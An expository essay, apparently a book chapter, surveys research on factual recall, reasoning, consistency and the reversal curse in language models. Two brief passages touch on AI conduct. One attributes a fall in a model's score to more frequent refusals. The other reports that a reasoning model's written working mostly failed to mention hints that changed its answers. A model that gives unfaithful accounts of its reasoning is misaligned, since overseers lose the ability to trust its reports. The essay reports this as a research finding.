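Models recall some facts about a famous subject much better than others. For places and institutions with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time and the founding or opening year 47 per cent. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Thousands of texts may name a bridge, but few mention when it opened. Training rewards a model for each appearance of a fact, so the year itself has to appear often enough.

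Li found the same with computer scientists. Models recognised researchers with fewer than 100 citations 7 per cent of the time and those with more than 10,000 citations 59 per cent of the time. Some researchers with few citations were recognised because they had created widely used software, which other people write about. A common name roughly halved the chance of recognition, presumably because the model has to distinguish between several people with the same name.

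When a model lacks a fact, it often produces a plausible substitute. Between 37 and 47 per cent of the answers about founding years were wrong, compared with under 1 per cent of those about capitals. A knowledge base would return nothing for a missing year, but for a language model almost any recent year is a reasonably likely continuation of "The museum opened in". In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as a Chinese hacking contest but generated fictitious names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the contest.

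Most invented answers probably don't come from errors in the training text. If they did, models from different companies should often make the same mistake. But when two such models both got a rare fact wrong, they almost never gave the same wrong answer. Versions of one model that shared their weights gave the same wrong answer in 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know, which reduces false answers but also makes it withhold some correct ones. Claude Opus's average score fell from 73.5 per cent in version 4.6 to 61.9 per cent in version 4.8, and Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals. His scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that declines to answer can score lower than one that guesses, even if it knows as much.

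### Facts that don't reach the answer

Models sometimes have information that their first answer doesn't show. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with 19,137 questions from the knowledge base YAGO. They left the model's weights unchanged but restricted the answers it could write. For a question about a footballer's clubs, for example, it could write only the names of clubs listed in YAGO.

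With the list, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 32.3 to 46.0 per cent. The score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 33.0 per cent with the list, slightly more than the larger model without it. On a harder set of questions, the larger model's score rose from 8.7 to 32.0 per cent with the list.

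Part of the gain comes from fairer scoring, since the list forces the model to use the expected form of a name. But the list also supplies information. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, Llama answered "marble" without the list and "Tuckahoe marble" with it. If that was the only marble on the list, the model could have picked it without knowing where the stone came from. The amount of hidden knowledge is probably between the two scores.

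Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers is a cleaner test, because it adds no outside information. Li compared 30 models with and without this step and found that it improved 18 of them. The average gain was only 2.3 percentage points, partly because some models refused more often when they reasoned first. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points overall, and its score on level six rose from 16.5 to 46.4 per cent. The benefit was largest for moderately rare facts and disappeared for the rarest, which the weights may not contain.

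## Whether correct answers come from reasoning or recall

A model that correctly says Oslo is further north than Madrid may have read that comparison, or it may have worked it out from what it knows about the two cities. The answer is the same either way, so experimenters have to ask questions that the model can't answer by recall alone. They can combine familiar things in a way not found in the training text, or invent names, as in the test with the dax, and supply the facts in the question. They can also make the answer depend on several facts at once.

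Each method can give misleading results. A new combination may resemble an old one closely enough for a rough association to give the right answer. Tests with invented names show whether a model can use facts it has just read, but not whether it can reason with facts in its weights. A question designed to need two steps may be answerable in one by a shortcut.

### Finding a football in two steps

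*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, twenty sets of short stories and questions generated by a simulated world. Each set tests one skill, such as counting, deduction or finding a route. In a story from the second set, John is in the playground and picks up a football, Bob goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. No sentence states the football's location, so a program has to combine where John is with the fact that he picked up the football. Facts remembered from training don't help, because in the next story John may be in the office.

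The LSTM that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used for comparison had 10,000 training questions for each task. It made no mistakes when one sentence contained the answer, but got 81.9 per cent of the questions wrong when it needed two sentences. The simulated world typically has six places, so picking one at random would be wrong about 83 per cent of the time.

This LSTM's error averaged 36.4 per cent over all twenty tasks. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms*, report an average of 27.3 per cent for an LSTM with the same amount of data, and *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) reports 28.7 per cent. The LSTMs with lower errors probably learned all the tasks together, which lets a network reuse what it learns about the language across tasks.

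Networks with a separate memory did far better. The table shows their best results with 10,000 questions per task, taken from the comparison in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016). The first LSTM has been added to the table. A network fails a task if it gets more than 5 per cent of the questions wrong.

| Network | Average error | Tasks failed |
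|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.4% | 16 |
| End-to-end memory network | 4.2% | 3 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 3.8% | 2 |
| Dynamic Memory Network, improved version | 2.8% | 1 |
| Recurrent Entity Network (EntNet) | 0.5% | 0 |

EntNet, the first network to pass all twenty, has a set of memory slots that it updates as it reads. Each slot $j$ has a fixed label $w_j$ and changing contents $h_j$, both of them vectors. For a sentence with vector $s$, the slot opens by the amount

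$$g_j=\sigma(s\cdot h_j+s\cdot w_j)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose one slot follows Mary and another follows a ball. "Mary picked up the ball" matches both labels, so both slots open, and the ball's slot now contains something about Mary. The next sentence, "Mary went to the garden", doesn't mention the ball, but it matches the contents of the ball's slot. That slot opens again and takes in the garden.

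Henaff and colleagues designed the network hoping it would learn to work like this, and they checked whether it had on one story. In a version with labels tied to particular words, the slots for all four people and both objects held the right locations at the end of the story, including those the question didn't ask about. The slots for rooms held nothing useful, presumably because no question in this task asks who is in a room.

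In another test, two agents moved around a grid of 100 squares, and the network had to predict where each one ended up. After training on sequences of up to 20 lines, EntNet had an error rate of 0 per cent at 40 lines, 1 per cent at 50 and 8 per cent at 80. It can't have memorised sequences of those lengths, so this is rather better evidence that it learned a rule than the scores on the twenty tasks.

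EntNet needed many training examples, though. With 1,000 training questions per task, it failed fifteen of the twenty tasks, and its average error rose to 29.6 per cent. The 0.5 per cent error in the table also comes from training ten copies of the network for each task and keeping the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

### What a world of six rooms leaves out

The stories in the bAbI tasks have a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically involve four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues expected a program that failed one of the tasks to fail at similar real tasks too, but they didn't think passing them all would amount to understanding language.

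Training and test stories also look much alike. Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020) say in *MEMO* that networks can exploit this repetition to reach the right answers through shortcuts. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) describes a check that replaces names such as Mary and John in the test stories with words that weren't in the training data. Existing memory networks did much worse with the new names, although the stories required the same reasoning.

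Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, tested new combinations. One original task teaches that an object moves with the person carrying it, and another that "he" refers to someone mentioned earlier. Tamari and colleagues wrote stories that required both. They trained each network on seven of the original tasks, then tested it on those tasks and on mixtures of them:

| Network | Original seven tasks | New combinations |
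|---|---|---|
| EntNet | 96.8% | 22.2% |
| STM, the best bAbI specialist at the time | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained on ordinary text | 99.98% | 57.7% |
| T5, pre-trained on ordinary text | 99.8% | 62.7% |

EntNet therefore had a serious weakness that its perfect record on the original tasks did not show. The two general-purpose transformers had no special memory for tracking people and objects, but they had been trained on a large amount of ordinary text before any bAbI stories. That earlier training seems to have helped more than EntNet's specialized memory.

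The low scores don't show that these networks couldn't learn the reasoning. Some of the new questions require knowing that two people must be in the same place when one gives the other something, which no original question required. When Tamari and colleagues trained T5 on a more varied set of 17,000 stories, its score on the new combinations rose to 95.8 per cent. Adding questions to the original stories, for a total of 190,000, raised it to only 71.6 per cent. On mixtures of twelve tasks, T5 scored only 84.8 per cent even after the varied training, and it did worst on questions that needed three or more facts.

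*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) describes a similar failure in pure logic. Researchers gave BERT a list of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. BERT was highly accurate on problems generated the same way as its training examples, but not on the same kind of problem generated differently. It had learned to use statistical clues such as the number of rules, since a problem with many rules is more likely to have a provable conclusion. Logic problems in general contain such clues, and nobody can remove them all. The researchers also showed that some setting of BERT's weights would solve these problems correctly, but training didn't find it.

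### News stories with the names removed

A model can also answer questions on a reading test from what it learned in training, without using the passage. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made hundreds of thousands of questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by deleting a name or similar term from a summary sentence. One question, based on a headline, was whether fish oils could help fight prostate X. A simple n-gram model trained on the Daily Mail would answer "cancer" without reading the article, because the newspaper so often reports on possible ways to fight cancer.

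Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced the names with codes and reshuffled the codes every time a network saw an article. In an example in *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a story about a producer who will not take the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson to court refers to Clarkson as "ent212". A network can't use anything it has learned about Clarkson here, because ent212 may stand for a country in the next article.

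Models could not answer the CNN questions from stored facts, so their scores depended on reading the articles. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (Madotto and Attardi, 2017) lists scores of 33.2 per cent for a method that always picks the most frequent name, 57 for an LSTM and 63 for the attentive reader, a network that weighs the words of the article against the question. A method based on the distance between matching words scored 50.9 per cent without a neural network, which suggests that many of the questions required little reasoning.

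Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, confirmed this by checking 100 questions by hand. For 54 of them, one sentence in the article matched the question or paraphrased it. Only two required information from several sentences. Another 25 contained processing errors or were too ambiguous for a person to answer with confidence, so the highest realistic score was about 75 per cent. Their own fairly simple systems reached 73.6 per cent on CNN and 76.6 per cent on the Daily Mail. The codes had kept out stored facts as intended, but they didn't make the questions a test of reasoning.

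### Winograd schemas and language models

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern designed the Winograd schema to require common sense. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two versions differ by only one word, so counting which words often appear together should help very little.

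Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried it with recurrent language models anyway. (Le had also worked on the 2015 conversation model.) Their program replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the two sentences. In the version that worked best, it scores only the words after the pronoun:

$$\text{score}(c)=P(\text{“is too big”}\mid\text{“The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because } c\text{”})$$

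The models, which were given no facts about luggage, estimate how probable "is too big" is after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase". The program chooses the noun that makes the phrase more probable. It leaves out the probability of the noun itself so that it doesn't favour the more common one.

A combination of 14 models got 63.7 per cent of the 273 questions right. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and the previous best was about 53. Trinh and Le considered this a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", which seems generous for a system that was wrong more than a third of the time. They also built one of their training collections by searching the web for documents that shared phrases with the test questions. This makes the result less impressive as evidence of general common sense, though it isn't the same as training on the answers.

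Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, listed three "serious flaws" in the paper and argued that no data-driven method could be a serious model of commonsense reasoning. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, objected to the scoring, because a program that picks the trophy in both versions of a question gets half the answers right without using the word that changes the answer. They proposed giving credit only for getting both versions right, which cuts the score for guessing to 25 per cent. Under their stricter method, popular language models without extra training on such questions did no better than chance.

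Language models beat the test soon after Trinh and Le's attempt. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported that a RoBERTa model trained on a large set of similar questions got 90.1 per cent of the original ones right. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Marcus, Morgenstern and two colleagues accepted that language models had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. The test may not have measured what its designers wanted, because some of the original questions turned out to have the kind of word associations that the design was supposed to exclude.

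WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers, was also meant as a harder replacement. Sakaguchi and colleagues removed problems that a simple classifier could solve using only RoBERTa's vectors. The best model in 2019 scored 79.1 per cent, while people scored 94. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, which was given only five worked examples of the task.

### How many legs a bird has

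The 2015 subtitle network gave the right number of legs for a cat and the wrong one for a spider. *Birds have four legs?! NumerSense* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tests this kind of question with 3,145 sentences in which the model has to fill in a number, such as "A bird usually has ___ legs".

Models often answered that birds have four legs. On a test of such number facts, the best model scored 54 per cent even after extra training on similar sentences, compared with 96 per cent for people. Small changes in wording could also change the answer. For example, BERT answered that a car has four wheels, but answered two if the sentence mentioned "round wheels".

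Lin and colleagues then replaced the subject of the sentence with each of a thousand random words. The models still tended to predict the same number, such as four for legs. A model with this bias gets cats, dogs and horses right even if it has stored nothing about any of them. The subtitle network's correct answer about cats may have come from the same kind of bias.

Current models rarely make this mistake about birds, but a correct answer from text still doesn't show that they can count legs. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave models pictures with one detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or a sports logo with an extra stripe. The models could give the usual numbers correctly, but when asked to count in the altered pictures, they were right only about 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they recalled the usual number instead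 of counting.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested recurrent networks on a tiny artificial language called SCAN. The network reads a command and writes out the actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK and "run left" becomes a left turn followed by RUN. After training on a random 80 per cent of SCAN's 20,910 commands, the best networks got more than 99 per cent of the rest right.

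Lake and Baroni then kept "jump" out of every longer training command. The network learned that "jump" means JUMP, and it learned thousands of other combinations, such as "walk twice" and "look and run left", but it first saw "jump twice" in the test. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The best recurrent network got about 1 per cent of the new jump commands right. It also did badly when the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, getting at most about 21 per cent right.

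We would expect this result from the philosophers' argument from systematicity, since nothing in the network's design ensures that what it learns about walking carries over to jumping. *Systematic Generalization* (2018) reports that general-purpose networks had a similar weakness in answering questions about pictures when the questions combined known words in new ways.

Later work showed that the weakness came partly from the training. In SCAN, "jump" appears only by itself and always with the same meaning, so the network can fit the training data without learning to treat it like the other verbs. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained a network on many versions of the task, shuffling the meanings of the verbs each time, so the network couldn't memorise what "jump" meant and had to work it out from a few examples. It then got more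 than 99 per cent of the jump commands right, but still failed on longer sequences.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model break each long command into shorter ones and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples in its input and no change to its weights, the model got 99.7 per cent of the long commands right. The SCAN commands had been on the web for years, so the model may have seen some of them. But remembered answers would have helped with any prompting method, and the same model got only 16 per cent right when its examples showed ordinary step-by-step working without first breaking up the command.

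### Combining two facts from the weights

In bAbI, the story contains the facts the model has to combine, and in SCAN, thousands of simple training commands show what the words mean. It is harder to combine two facts that the model learned separately while training on ordinary text. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked GPT-3 questions such as what the telephone calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace is. The model has to recall that Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's code is 52, without writing any intermediate steps.

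"Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models" reports that when GPT-3 could answer both parts of a question correctly on their own, it still got about 40 per cent of the combined questions wrong. Larger versions answered more of the separate questions correctly, but the share of failures didn't shrink. This is some evidence against the view that a network only needs more parameters, at least when it has to answer immediately.

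The order of a transformer's layers may explain these failures. If "Mexico" is computed only in the late layers, the earlier layers that hold facts about Mexico can't use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late* by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the network continue from there. In up to 66 per cent of the failures, at least one such copy produced the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers for each question, so some of these successes may be luck, but the result fits the explanation well.

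A model may answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. If its training text often mentions a singer together with her mother's home town, the model can connect them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions with such links. The best models still combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the missing middle step was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year. So these models can do some reasoning silently, but this ability depends heavily on the kind of fact.

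A stricter test uses invented facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on facts about made-up people, with the two facts needed for each question in different documents. The models learned both facts, but they did no better than chance at combining them without writing out the middle step. When they could write it out, they often succeeded.

### Writing out the steps

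Writing down the first answer helps because the model can then use it as input. Once it has written "Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico", all its layers can use "Mexico" to work on the second question. The model also does more computation, since it runs through its layers again for every word it writes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few examples with written working to the input of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's score on primary-school maths problems rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. Its weights had not changed, so it already had the ability in some form, though its shorter answers had not revealed it.

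Developers then began training models to produce such working. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started with an ordinary language model and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers to maths and programming problems. They did not show this version how to write a solution. Its score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and its working became longer as it learned to go back and check its steps.

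A model's written working is arguably an explicit representation, since people can read its statements and the model uses them to reach further ones. If so, the model benefits from explicit facts, as McCarthy would have expected. But unlike in Cyc, where people wrote the rules, the network writes these facts itself in ordinary language, and the rules for getting from one line to the next are still in its weights.

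A model's written working also isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

A model's written steps can also follow a familiar pattern instead of the problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points for some models and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. The smaller drop suggests that such training does more than improve recall of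 standard problems, though in 2024 it had not stopped irrelevant remarks from causing errors.

### Common sense and theorems in 2026

Scores on the older common-sense tests are no longer good evidence for or against common sense in the best models. In 2023, GPT-4 already scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Surge AI (2022), in *HellaSwag or HellaBad?*, checked a sample of its questions and found errors in 36 per cent, such as nonsensical text or several equally good answers. A nearly perfect score on such a test partly means that the model has learned which mistakes the test's makers tend to make. The questions and answers have also been on the web for years, so later models may have been trained on them.

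New mathematics avoids the problem of leaked answers. In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions that each involve three of them. With 100 variables, there are about $10^{30}$ possible settings. Methods faster than trying them all already existed, but under the hypothesis, the time for the hardest cases must still grow like $2^{cn}$, for some fixed $c$ above zero.

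*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) described a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, which the hypothesis rules out. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, in work OpenAI released on 26 October.

The model can't have recalled the algorithm, because nobody had published one. Much of the literature also assumed that no such algorithm existed, so the training text would have biased the model against finding one. The model still reached the correct conclusion, and doing so against the suggestion of the training text is among the hardest tests of reasoning. It probably recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and EntNet and the SCAN networks couldn't recombine what they had learned.

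So networks trained on text can do more than repeat it. The result is less informative about everyday common sense. Mathematical problems have exact definitions and a clear standard of success, which also makes them easy to train on. There is no equally clear way to check a model's prediction of how a tired toddler will react to a broken biscuit.

It also gives little evidence of how often such a model is right. Even rare mistakes add up over many steps, as in Cyc's long arguments, so a long proof is possible only if the model itself, a person or a proof checker finds the mistakes.

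A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It relies on definitions and theorems written in a formal language, so it is an explicit knowledge representation. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

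Lenat had a different division of labour in mind. Cyc had to find its arguments by itself, and its general theorem prover kept running out of time. In the new proofs, the learned model finds the argument and the explicit system checks it. The reasoning therefore can't be credited to the checker, but the checker lets people trust a result without trusting the model that produced it.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone defines 3-SAT wrongly, Lean will accept a correct proof about the wrong problem. People still have to read the statement, and they usually want to understand the proof as well. A non-public Anthropic model found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and Lean certified it. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, wrote that human experts had also gone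 through the proof and understood it.

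## Whether a model gives one answer to one question

A knowledge base with the triple (France, capital, Paris) uses that one entry to answer what the capital of France is, whether Paris is the capital of France, and which country has Paris as its capital. Changing the entry changes all three answers. Training a network rewards the right next word in each sentence separately, so the network may learn to answer one of these questions and still get the others wrong.

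Conversation networks gave contradictory answers from the start. One reply from the 2015 subtitle network gave its job as lawyer, and another gave it as doctor. A later network, trained on 25 million Twitter exchanges, gave Los Angeles, Madrid and England as answers to three similar questions about where it lived.

### A vector for each speaker

Li, Galley and colleagues, who had also worked on generic replies, tried to fix this in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*. An ordinary conversation network learns from thousands of people as if they were a single speaker. Li and colleagues instead gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, which the network received along with every word of that user's replies. In a simple recurrent network, the step would become

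$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + V s)$$

where $s$ is the speaker's vector and $V$ is a table of weights applied to it. (Their network was an LSTM, which uses $s$ in every gate.)

The network learned the numbers in $s$ during training, along with its other weights, and nobody entered the users' ages or home towns. Users who wrote alike therefore got similar vectors. If one British-sounding user had said that he lived in the UK, the network became more likely to give that answer for another British-sounding user, even if nobody had asked her where she lived.

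To measure the effect, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as which country and which city someone lives in. Judges compared the new network's answers with those of an ordinary one. With ties excluded, they rated the new network at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7 per cent of cases, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. They rated it clearly more consistent in 6.1 per cent of cases and clearly less consistent in 1.6 per cent.

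One simulated user came from England, lived in London and was 18 both times the question came up. Another lived in Jakarta but came from England, and studied business in one answer and psychology in the next. The speaker's vector makes some answers more likely, but the network doesn't check a reply against its earlier replies. A program with a written profile would look up the same entry each time.

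### The same question in other words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models gave the same answer to a factual question when only the wording changed. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations and had BERT and similar models fill in the blanks from a list of plausible answers.

The most consistent model, a large BERT, gave matching answers to 61.1 per cent of the pairs of patterns. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but answered Madagascar when the wording was "native to" and Luxembourg when it was "-born person". Some of the inconsistency presumably came from guesses about facts BERT had never learned. But even for facts that it got right in at least one wording, the figure was only 65.2 per cent.

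Consistency is easy to achieve without knowledge. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is always consistent, and in this test it was right 23.1 per cent of the time. Elazar and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT to make matching predictions for different wordings of the same question. On relations left out of this training, its consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent and its accuracy improved slightly. When they left out the usual training on filling in blanks, consistency reached 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent.

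Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded, though this barely shows in average scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions, the newest of them GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 per cent on one set of factual questions in their original wording and 37.4 per cent on average across all wordings. Yet in the worst case, rewording changed 23 per cent of a model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse.

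By contrast, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests on models up to GPT-5.2. The two results are compatible because the paper compared overall distributions of scores. If a model answered half the questions correctly in one wording and only the other half in another, the distributions would match even though the model answered no question correctly in both wordings.

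A model's answers can also vary with where a fact falls in the response and who is asking. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), accuracy fell from 51 per cent for facts near the beginning of a response to 30 per cent for later ones. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to users from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but Claude Haiku 3.5 was more consistent than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

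### Adding the word "not"

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the answer should change. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". When they added a negation to everyday facts from ConceptNet, the large BERT's first choice stayed the same in 31.3 per cent of cases, and ELMo's in 63.5 per cent. The models seemed to pick words associated with "birds" and ignore the "not".

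Kassner and Schütze then trained a BERT from scratch to predict missing words in artificial sentences, half of them negative. It memorised most of the sentences, but when it had learned that something was good, it usually failed to infer that the thing was not bad. It did learn negation from further training on sentences labelled true or false, after which it classified new ones with 100 per cent accuracy.

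In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested current models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the model had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer 52 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 per cent. Inside several open models, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" weakened the original answer and strengthened a stock alternative, such as Paris. If the original preference for Madrid was strong enough, the model still answered Madrid. This explains why models failed more often on the answers they were most confident in.

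These figures probably overstate how much trouble negation causes in ordinary use, because people rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a typo. But the wording of a negation can affect accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation used a prefix or the word "not".

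### Tom Cruise's mother

Supporters of learned parameters should expect a model that can name a man's mother to be able to name that woman's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When given the parents it had named and asked for their child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

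Texts mention Cruise far more often than his mother, so GPT-4 may have seen few sentences that begin with her name. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each stated in only one order. When the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest model named the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name had come first in training, the model could not do this at all, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

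The models could reverse a fact they had just read in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic. They probably failed to reverse facts learned in training because training adjusts the weights to predict the description after the name, which doesn't help the network predict the name after the description.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by hiding words in the training sentences, so that the network sometimes had to predict the first name from the rest. BERT then reversed 86.4 per cent of the facts about invented celebrities, but none if the training never hid the first name. The network's vectors for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that it had stored the two directions separately instead of as one fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language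 Models via Identity Bridge*, used a different training recipe to raise a billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent.

The gap between forward and reversed questions is much smaller in recent large models. Calderon and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in its original context. For stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the difference fell from nine percentage points to two.

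In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues concluded that models store the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But the answer options weaken this conclusion, because they let a model use the direction it learned. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played.

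### One fact in six formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model draws on the same stored fact when the type of task changes. They used OLMo-3, a language model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They tested 105 copies of the 7-billion-parameter version on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They presented each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

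A fact counted as known in a format once the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it knew a quarter of the facts that way. If all formats use the same stored fact, then

$$E(f,t)\le \max\{E(f,\text{other}),\ E(t)\}$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the point in training when fact $f$ first appears in format $t$, $E(f,\text{other})$ is when it first appears in any other format, and $E(t)$ is when the model becomes competent in format $t$. For example, the model became competent at multiple choice by step 99,000, so if it could complete "The capital city of France is" by then, it should also have been able to pick Paris from a list.

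Elhelo and colleagues could test the prediction on 1,031 combinations of a fact and a format. In 47.9 per cent of them, the fact had not appeared by the expected point. A version with 32 billion parameters did no better, at 50.3 per cent. The table gives the results for the smaller model:

| Format | Example | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | The capital city of France is | 32% |
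| Picking the wrong option | What is NOT the capital city of France? | 42% |
| Filling a blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 47% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 50% |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | 65% |
| Multiple choice | Paris, Hanoi, Brasília or Sofia? | 72% |

Facts the model could state usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only recognise, which makes sense because recognising a fact requires less than stating it.

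Competence in a quarter of the facts is a low threshold, so some of the delays may only mean that the model was still getting better at the format. Elhelo and colleagues therefore split the variation in the model's answers by cause. If some facts and some formats were just harder than others, particular combinations of the two should explain none of the variation. In the final model, these combinations accounted for 23 per cent of the variation, the format by itself for 3 per cent, and differences in wording for 39 per cent.

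They then searched four other models for the parts responsible. For each fact and format, a program looked for a small set of attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and feed-forward units whose removal would spoil the model's answer about that fact in that format, without affecting the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. In OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, for facts about official languages, removing a set lowered accuracy in its own format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format, and accuracy elsewhere by at most 8 per cent.

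The experiment can't establish whether the network keeps a separate copy of the fact for each format. The search excluded any part whose removal harmed several formats, so it would have missed any shared store. The sets could be separate routes from a shared store to the answer. Either way, a large part of what the network needs to answer in one format is specific to that format.

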